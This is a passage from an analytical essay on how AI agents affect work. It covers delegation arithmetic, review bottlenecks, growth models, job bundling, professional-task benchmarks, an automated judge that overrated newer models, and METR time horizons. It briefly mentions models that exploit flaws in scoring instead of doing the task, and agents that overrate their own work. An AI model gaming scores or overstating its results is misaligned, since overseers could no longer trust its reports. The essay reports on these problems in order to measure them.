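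*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the calculation leaves out AI's potential to speed up research. It argues that even a moderate shift toward research that relies on heavy computing could double productivity growth. The earliest forecasts for 2030 depend on AI speeding up research. The calculation is also limited because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and agents that did most knowledge work would not be a small change. Acemoglu's result is best read as an estimate of what happens if firms use AI for about 5% of their work, with moderate cost savings. It does not forecast what agents will be able to do, so it is weak evidence against the task claim.

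### When delegation saves time

The saving per task depends on how often the agent succeeds and how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person h hours. The person gives it to an agent that costs c, converted into hours of the person's pay, and then spends v hours checking the result. With probability p the result is good enough to use. Otherwise the person discards it and does the task by hand. The expected time is

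c + v + (1 − p)h,

which is less than h only if p is greater than (v + c)/h.

Suppose a task takes a person four hours, an agent costs almost nothing to run, and the person does the task themselves if the agent fails. If checking the agent's work takes half an hour, delegation saves time on average when the agent succeeds more than 12.5% of the time. With a success rate of 60%, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.1 hours, a little over half of the original four. If checking takes an hour, the threshold doubles to 25%. An agent that succeeds 16% of the time then brings the expected time to 1 + 0.84 × 4 = 4.36 hours, which is longer than doing the task without it. An agent that fails at 40% of its tasks can therefore be well worth using if its failures are quick to spot.

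OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same calculation for a set of professional tasks on which experts compare AI models' work with that of human professionals. A task took an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. The paper counts an attempt as a success if the graders preferred it to the human version, and assumes that the expert does the task when the attempt fails. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task and failed 61% of the time, so the expected time per task was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes.

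| Model | Success rate | Speedup with no review | Speedup with one try, then redo by hand | Speedup with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The break-even success rate here is about 28%, and o4-mini is barely above it. Retrying after each failure has the same threshold, because the expected time becomes (v + c)/p. It increases the gain from an agent above the threshold and the loss from one below it, as GPT-4o's row shows. The formula also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, so it may overstate the benefit of retrying, since an agent that misunderstood the request may misunderstand it again. Patwardhan and colleagues note that it may also understate the benefit, because an expert would improve the instructions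 after a failure and review faster with practice.

The assumption about failures matters more. When other experts looked at the attempts that GPT-5 had lost, they rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest were usable. If the expert redid only the unusable ones, the same formula would give a speedup of about 2.2, not 1.12. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) allows repairs to take anywhere from no time to as long as a complete redo, and concludes that the speedup lies between 1.12 and 3.56. Even a perfect, instantaneous model could not make this process more than 3.7 times faster if a person still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result.

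### The cost of skipping the check

Checking less can get around that limit, but missed errors take time to fix later. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One finds and fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes with both errors still in it. The second analyst saves another 28 minutes, so the shortcut is worthwhile only if each error takes less than 14 minutes to fix later. The delegation formula leaves out this later work because it assumes that the checker catches every failure. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation also omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

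In Lijo's model of checking, the point at which a person can reasonably stop depends on how likely an error is and how much time catching it would save. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix now and 600 minutes to deal with if it slips through. Catching it saves 590 minutes, and if a draft contains an error, the first minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding it. Checking is therefore worth the time if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 ÷ 590). Above that rate, a better AI model makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the errors left in it, because a sensible worker checks less when drafts contain fewer errors.

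Confirming that the error rate is below 0.85% is the hard part, because a company would need to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident of it. The finance department that produces one budget report a month would need 29 years. A company producing forty a month would need about nine months, provided the model and the kind of report stayed the same. This suggests that one-off work will need human checking for longer than high-volume, standardized work, even if agents are equally good at both.

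People who trust an agent too much will look productive until the agent's errors need repair. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses more than 33 once later repairs are counted. Lijo tested this on an AI model that reviewed another model's briefs. When 30% of the drafts contained an error and the reviewer was told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when it was told the true rate. The experiment involved one reviewing model with the costs written into its instructions, so people may behave differently.

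### Bottlenecks and weak links

Review is an example of a bottleneck, a part of the work that does not speed up with the rest. Suppose agents eliminate 80% of the hours in a job and nobody can speed up the other 20%. Work that used to take ten hours now takes two, so output per worker rises at most fivefold, however good the agents become at the tasks they already do. Automating the last few tasks can raise output per worker far more than automating the first few, because eliminating half the hours allows a doubling, while eliminating 95% allows a twentyfold increase.

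The remaining tasks may even take longer than before. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. A model takes over the writing, but the programmer needs twice as long to debug code they didn't write, so debugging fills the whole day and the model saves no time.

Bottlenecks limit output, but they do not necessarily protect jobs. In the example where 80% of the hours are gone, the claim about hours is already true, and employment stays level only if demand also grows fivefold.

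Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, published in 1993, adds the quality of each task to the argument. It is named after the cheap rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, making the rest of an expensive machine worthless. In the model, the qualities of the separate tasks multiply. If a report goes through five steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, the whole report has a 77% chance of being right. If the chance for one step drops to 50%, the chance for the whole report drops to 41%.

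Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, and those tasks become more valuable because everything else depends on them. Pay can therefore rise while automation is partial. A firm may also benefit from automating several tasks together even when automating them one at a time would not be worthwhile. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks as if they were independent, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. Workers are protected only as long as people still do the tasks that everything else depends on.

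Jones and Tonetti apply a milder version to the whole economy. Their "weak links" are tasks that substitute poorly for one another, so more of one hardly makes up for a shortage of another. With two tasks, for example, output might be 1/(1/A + 1/B), where A and B are the amounts of each task done. If both are 2, output is 1. Raising A tenfold brings output only to 1.8, and even an infinite amount of A brings it only to 2. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), an account of a paper by Jones, applies the point to software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy. Free and unlimited software would give only a small boost. Computing power has become roughly 100 million times cheaper since the early 1970s, but growth in income per person has stayed near 2% a year.

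In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. In Epoch AI's most conservative scenario for fully automating remote work, the economy doubles, so the results depend heavily on how a model links cognitive work to the rest of the economy. Modest growth is also compatible with enormous displacement. In Jones's calculation the workforce claim is entirely true, but physical work and other inputs limit growth, and those limits do not protect office workers from being replaced.

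### What happens when agents do the remaining tasks

In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060. The paper is preliminary, and the two economists measure which tasks were automated in the past by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

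*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) replies that the model includes little that is specific to AI. Innovation in the model improves all tasks in the same general way, although companies have good reason to direct research at their bottlenecks. The model has no separate channel for AI that improves AI, and it treats human labor, which grows slowly, as the only alternative to ordinary capital. The essay proposes adding "digital workers", whose number grows with investment. If they can do the tasks that people still do, scarce human labor no longer limits output.

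The disagreement is mostly about timing. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people completely at any task once they are productive enough, so adding digital workers mostly means assuming that this happens sooner. Bayesian Investor makes this point directly in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because automation will come earlier than Jones considers. Neither theory establishes when machines will be productive enough. In a finance department, that bottleneck would disappear once agents could get the facilities figure from a busy colleague and notice that it covers the wrong month.

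### "The task is not the job"

The economist Luis Garicano doubts that jobs can be split up so easily. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, he argues that employers pay for bundles of tasks, and that the effect of AI depends on how much it costs to separate one task from the rest. If separation costs little, the bundle is weak, so AI takes over the task and the human role shrinks. In a strong bundle, separation costs enough that a person still sells the whole service and AI helps with part of the work. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by Garicano, Li and Wu, develops the idea in a formal model.

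Garicano gives three reasons why a bundle may hold together.

- Demand may be unpredictable. A routine customer call can turn into a delicate one, and a manager at a Chinese customer service firm said that switching back and forth between AI and people would cost too much.
- Doing one task may make a person better at another, as when a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan more accurately.
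- It may be impossible to tell whose contribution caused a bad result, and banks, regulators and clients want somebody they can hold responsible.

His examples are less reassuring than he suggests. A 2013 estimate gave accountants a 94% chance of automation, yet official projections show their numbers growing by 5% through 2034. Bookkeeping clerks, who do the more separable part of the same work, are projected to decline by 6%. Travel agents, whose bundle turned out to be weak, have lost more than 60% of their jobs since the dot-com peak. The remaining agents moved to complicated, expensive trips, and average weekly earnings in the business rose from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average. The travel agents' case is roughly what the workforce claim would look like in a single occupation.

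Garicano also argues that because contracts and procedures never cover everything, somebody needs the authority to decide what they leave open, such as whose budget covers an unexpected repair bill. People accept such decisions partly because the person who makes them can be sued, fired or publicly blamed, which an AI agent cannot be, however good its judgment. Garicano concedes that AI could in principle acquire such standing, but the courts, licenses and registries that give it to people took centuries to develop.

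### Reorganizing around agents

Companies can also change how tasks are bundled. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a workflow in which AI performs several consecutive steps and a person checks only the final output. This can make it worthwhile to automate a step that a person does better. Suppose a workflow has three one-hour steps, and each check takes 0.6 hours. The agent never fails at the first and third steps but succeeds at the second only 55% of the time, below the 60% needed to justify delegating that step alone. If a person does the second step and checks the other two separately, the work takes 2.2 hours. If the agent does all three steps and a person does one 0.6-hour check at the end, the expected time is 0.6 + 0.45 × 3, or 1.95 hours, even though the person must redo all three steps after any failure.

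Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in how firms already use AI. The steps that AI performs tend to sit next to each other, and firms use AI less in jobs whose exposed steps are scattered among human ones. An exposure score would not distinguish between the two kinds of job. The result also suggests that firms will get more from agents if they rearrange the work first, for instance by collecting all the figures for a budget report before the drafting starts. Rearranging work takes time, which is one reason use might lag behind capability.

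*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* explains the boundaries of jobs as a compromise between wasting an expert's expensive time on easy tasks and passing those tasks to somebody else, who must then reconstruct what has already been done. AI that carries this context from one worker to the next could change who does what without automating any task. It would also weaken some of Garicano's strong bundles, which stay together because handoffs are difficult.

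Authority is harder to rearrange, but it may not require many people. If one finance manager can answer for reports that agents prepare for ten departments, the need for an accountable human protects the manager's job but does little to protect the jobs of the analysts who used to write them. Garicano expects the number of managers to grow because organizations will have more conflicts and ambiguity to resolve. His argument is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but it does not establish how many people that takes.

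## Tests on self-contained professional tasks

Whether delegation saves time depends largely on how often an agent's work is good enough to use, which benchmarks of paid work try to measure. Their designers collect tasks that professionals are paid to do, give them to an AI agent, and compare the result with a professional's or with a list of things a correct answer must contain. The scores are the most direct evidence on the task claim, that people can hand whole tasks to agents and accept the results, but they depend heavily on which tasks the designers picked, what they gave the agent and who graded the work.

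Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, compare three of these benchmarks.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 480 (all public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Kind of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, management consulting and corporate law | Freelance projects, mostly with visual or audio output |
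| Where tasks come from | Experts write them | Experts write them and make them hard for AI | Freelancers sell past projects |
| What the agent gets | Only the information it needs | Much more than it needs | Only the information it needs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Who grades | Experts, against a professional's work | An AI model, against a checklist | Trained people, against a professional's work |
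| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The scores in the last row are all from the same month, and the best models on the three benchmarks were of the same generation. Even so, the scores differ enough that people could have cited them to argue either that AI could already do most professional work or that it could do hardly any.

### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval around 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally, chosen from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, with about five people contributing to each task. In one task, the agent does the work of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The agent receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and produces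 the quote as an Excel file.

Experts compare the agent's file with one made by a professional and choose the better one or call it a tie. In February 2026 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%. Brand and Burnham prefer the combined figure of 74%, because on some tasks there is little room to improve on a competent professional. They also point out that outsiders know little about the comparisons, including whether the experts judge as a paying customer would or are swayed by a tidy layout.

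Some of the tasks are also becoming outdated. More than half depend on web research, and about 5% are written from a date that has now passed. One requires a forecast of the energy market for the first half of 2025, which is much easier for a model that can look up what happened. The 74% figure is also old for this field. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released later in the year, according to an October 2026 article by EconoTimes.

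GDPval covers 44 of the 1,016 occupations in the American government's classification. Extending it would be expensive. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* that its questions alone cost more than $500,000 to produce. They built a substitute for under $1,000 that can produce tests for every occupation. One language model plays a worker in a given occupation and writes a request that worker might make, a second checks the request, and a third judges the answers. The results predict models' GDPval scores by occupation better than general ability tests do. But the method tests answers to chat messages rather than finished documents, as GDPval does, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are of higher quality.

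### APEX-Agents

Mercor, the company that created APEX-Agents, hired investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers to write the benchmark's tasks. In one task, the agent has to determine whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. It must find the facts of the breach in a file system that also contains an unrelated client's documents and articles about privacy laws elsewhere. In another, the agent works out what shareholders would gain if a company became a real estate investment trust, and the relevant files are mixed with files about other companies.

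This clutter makes the setting more like an office than GDPval's neatly packaged tasks are. The agent has no web access, and about 90% of the tasks call for a written answer rather than a file. A language model grades each answer against a rubric, which lists specific facts that a correct answer should contain. In February the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 30%.

That figure is a poor estimate of how much banking or legal work AI could do. During review, Mercor's experts and language models revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how far the revisions had moved the tasks from ordinary work. They also suspect that the scaffold lowered the models' scores. It offers 79 tools, many of which repackage common programming functions, and the agent has to manage them itself, so a general coding agent might have done better.

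A newer benchmark, GDPx, uses harder tasks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, commissioned 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers. The tasks cover 11 fields that the firm expects to benefit most from the strongest models, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. The scores are low partly because safety filters block work in biology and cybersecurity, and because finance and legal tasks earn no partial credit by default. The scores help to rank models, but a score of 19% is not a direct measure of how much of the work in these professions a model can do.

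### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the three that uses work somebody had already done for a client. The researchers advertised on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and bought samples of past work from experienced people there. They added a few dozen projects from elsewhere, with their creators' permission. After discarding unsuitable or incomplete projects, they had 240, which had taken more than 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

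Each project has a written brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work, which the agent does not see. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, and realistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that developed the index with the company Scale AI, shows several models' attempts in its July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the Center judged that a client would not have accepted it as finished work.

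The researchers first tried grading with detailed rubrics but abandoned them because an agent's work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design. Instead, three people independently compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority of the three find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

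Graders spent an average of 11.4 minutes per project. In the first round, they agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their grading was reliable. Almost every project failed, and two graders who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the risk of false passes by auditing every piece of AI work that graders accepted. They expect agreement to fall as AI work improves, because the remaining flaws will be harder to spot.

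The best agent in October 2025, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. These were cheaper than average, so they accounted for only 1.2% of the total value. Many of the failures were basic. Across all agents, nearly 18% of submissions contained corrupt or unusable files and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

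The choice of projects biases the result in both directions. The index excludes work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, which is probably harder for agents. But it also excludes back-end programming, which builds the parts of software that users never see, because graders could not easily assess it in a web viewer. AI is unusually good at programming and was still weak at visual work, so the index may have understated what agents could do across all remote work.

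This emphasis on visual work probably explains most of the gap between 4% on the index and 74% on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety later found that success did not fall as projects got longer, although Brand and Burnham had earlier attributed part of the gap to the length of the freelance projects. Agents still failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some coding that would take a person hours.

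### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores on the index rose slowly until the spring of 2026 and then very quickly. The figures up to July come from the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The newest come from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), an analyst's account of the comparison that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2 on November 9. Manus is a standalone product, the GPT models are OpenAI's, and the others are Anthropic's.

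| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

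The last column, calculated from the percentages, shows that some models are only a few projects apart. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by one project. The leaderboard gives no margins of error, but treating the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work gives margins of about five percentage points either way for Fable 5 and six for Fable 5.2. The overall rise is far too large to be due to chance.

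Fable 5's score also came from an interrupted test. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, American export controls halted the evaluation after 218 projects, when its score was 16.1%. Had Fable 5 failed the remaining 22, it would still have scored 14.6%, well ahead of Opus 4.8.

The best score has doubled roughly every three months since October 2025, but from 41.3% it can double only once more without exceeding 100%. Hinchcliffe warns against extending the trend to 2030 for this reason, and against treating 41.3% as the share of the world's jobs that will disappear.

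### Better models or better test conditions

Some of the rise comes from changes in how the researchers ran the tests. In the first round, agents in the researchers' own scaffolds had one hour per project and little relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. Scale Labs capped each attempt at $30. By July 2026 an agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The researchers also switched to the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers, and added a tool for operating graphical software.

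The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends back objections, as a demanding client would. The first agent revises until the critic has no more objections or the budget runs out. The Center reports that this improved results but does not say by how much. The July results also do not include an older model rerun under the new conditions, which would be the simplest way to separate the effect of those conditions from that of newer models.

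The published scores still allow a rough estimate of how much the changes in test conditions mattered. Opus 4.5, tested after an early increase in time and software, succeeded on nine projects, only three more than Manus. In July, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 6.3% and 8.3% with the full set of improvements, including the critic. Even if the newer models had contributed nothing, the change in conditions since Opus 4.6 would account for only about four percentage points of Opus 4.8's score. Fable 5 scored 7.5 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 with the same time limit and the same kind of critic.

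More than half of the 13-point rise between October and July therefore appeared when the model changed and the setup stayed much the same. Fable 5's larger budget may have helped, although the researchers set both budgets so that most attempts would finish before reaching the limit. The effects of the model and the setup may also be hard to separate even in principle. A strong model may gain much more than a weak one from 24 hours and a critic, because the weak model cannot fix the faults the critic finds. The same uncertainty applies to the rise from 15.8% to 41.3%, since conditions may have changed again after July.

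The larger budgets also affect whether using the agent would save a client money. Suppose a client pays for one attempt and hires a professional at the average price of $633 if it fails. If the attempt uses its whole budget, it pays for itself only when the agent succeeds more than 8% of the time with a $50 budget, or 24% with a $150 budget. Opus 4.8 would therefore roughly break even and Fable 5 would lose money, even though Fable 5 succeeds almost twice as often. Fable 5.2 would save the client a good deal on the same budget as Fable 5, and Anthropic also cut its price per unit of text, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The calculation understates the savings in one way, because most attempts cost less than the limit, but overstates them in another, because it ignores the client's time and assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on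 cheap ones.

### Why an automated judge overrated the newest models

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI agent could replace the graders. This judge opened the tested agent's work and the professional's in real applications, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers calibrated the judge on four older systems by adjusting a single threshold until it passed about 3.3% of their work, the same share that human graders had passed. They then used it to grade two newer models.

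| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

On 240 projects, the judge passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's submissions and people passed 15, so people rejected at least 28 of the submissions that the judge passed. An employer who relied on a judge like this would accept a lot of bad work and overestimate the number of acceptable submissions by a factor of about three.

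According to the researchers, this is because grading this kind of work requires the same skills as doing it, and agents lack those skills. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A grader has to open the 3D file and examine the geometry to discover this. An AI judge that cannot reliably operate the software may look only at the picture.

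Calibration could not fix the problem, because it matched the total number of passes on the older systems' work without making the judge better at telling good work from bad. For example, a judge might respond mostly to how finished a submission looks. The older systems' work was often visibly broken, so a strict threshold on appearance would give about the right total. Newer models produce far more work that looks finished but has hidden faults, and much of it would pass the same threshold. The judge can still rank models fairly well, because models whose work looks better usually do better work too. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match.

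The critic may have widened the gap. In July the agents revised their work until the critic, another AI agent, stopped objecting, which could favor work that satisfies an AI over work that would satisfy a client. The researchers had calibrated the judge on older systems that had no critic. No published test separates this effect from the general improvement in appearance, but companies that use one AI agent to check another's work would face the same risk.

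This problem affects other benchmarks to different degrees. OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval, which agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The AI grading in APEX-Agents is easier to defend, because a language model can check whether a memo identifies the right clause without operating any design software. But a grading rubric will miss faults that its author did not think of, such as advice that is correct but useless to the client. A human grader who spends 11 minutes on a week's work will also miss some errors.

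### What full marks would mean

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on all three benchmarks would not show that AI could take over these professions. In every task, the agent works alone from instructions that never change, has nobody to answer its questions, and submits one result. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent all the information it needs. APEX-Agents makes the agent search for that information, but all of it is available. The tasks are also isolated from the company's policies, strategy and other work, and the designers removed confidential details from the data, which may have made it simpler.

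To turn the October budget report into a self-contained test, a benchmark designer would put the figures from sales and facilities in a folder, check that the facilities figure covered October, and test the agent only on reconciling the accounts and writing the draft. An agent with a perfect score could still fail to notice on the job that a colleague had sent September's figure, because the test includes only the correct one.

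The freelance projects are less artificial in this respect, since freelancers often receive a brief and some files from a client they barely know. Brand and Burnham accept that the clean setup is more realistic for this kind of work. A score near 100% on the index would come closer to supporting the hours claim for, say, freelance animators than a perfect GDPval score would for account managers. But even these briefs are tidier than the originals, because the freelancers who supplied them already knew how the projects had turned out, and the researchers went back to them for clarifications and missing materials. In a real commission, the freelancer may spend a good part of the job finding out what the client wants.

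Mazeika and colleagues agree that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded. They still think high scores could have wide implications. A calculator could replace people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the jobs they took next. An AI model that could do all current remote work, without having been trained narrowly for the test, would probably have general skills it could apply to new jobs as they appeared. This argument is weaker if the model was trained to do well on the benchmark. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) list such training among the reasons why scores are ahead of performance on real work, along with the preference for tasks that are easy to grade. Keeping most of the freelance projects private makes it harder to train on them directly, but developers can still train on similar ones.

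Recent results support the more cautious view for now. In November, a week after the 41.3% result, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

High scores would still change how people spend the day. Brand and Burnham expect other professionals to follow programmers in spending less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results. Based on OpenAI's time estimates for GDPval, an expert who accepts 39% of a model's attempts, as with GPT-5, and redoes the rest spends about 31% of their time reviewing. At 74% acceptance, reviewing takes about half their time, and the average task takes 214 minutes of the expert's time. At 100%, the expert only reviews. That would save a lot of time on the benchmark's tasks, but they represent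 only the part of the job that comes with complete instructions.

To find the obstacles that would remain in practice, Wan and colleagues used a language model to simulate workers in every American occupation doing their tasks with a chatbot, and recorded where the time savings stopped. Apart from work that requires physical presence, the main obstacles were privacy rules and company systems that the chatbot could not reach. The result is only suggestive because the workers were simulated, but neither obstacle appears in a benchmark that puts all the files in one folder.

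## The length of task that AI can complete

Benchmark percentages are a poor way to follow progress over several years, because a score of 40% on one benchmark may take more skill than 70% on another. METR's time horizon instead measures ability by how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has about a 50% chance of completing. The longest horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. If it keeps growing at anything like that pace, it will exceed a year of full-time work by 2030.

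METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large part of the knowledge workforce. Predicting AI coworkers from task lengths requires several more assumptions, some of them doubtful.

### How METR measures a horizon

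According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures the length of tasks by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and timing their work. They have about five years' experience on average. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and it asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three people finish in two, four and eight hours, for example, the length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks.

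An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software usually checks the result. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to the agent's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where P is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Only the ratio of t to h matters, which means that the curve works on the logarithm of time. Going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

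A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. When METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks the agent always completed could hand those over with some confidence, but the horizon alone does not identify them.

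Each task also has to be a single coherent piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour math problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could do the problems in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### From an hour to 27 hours

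In its first report, in March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, revised the set of tasks and recalculated the results for 14 models. The table gives some of the recalculated results and the later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Planned Obsolescence reported.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
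|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The ranges are wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Because older models' estimates fell and newer ones' rose, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The estimates also depend on the statistical analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a modeling mistake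 whose correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable on these tasks.

It therefore built harder tasks. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original pace. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later implies a doubling every 4.2 months, which is close enough to 3.6 given that the tasks changed.

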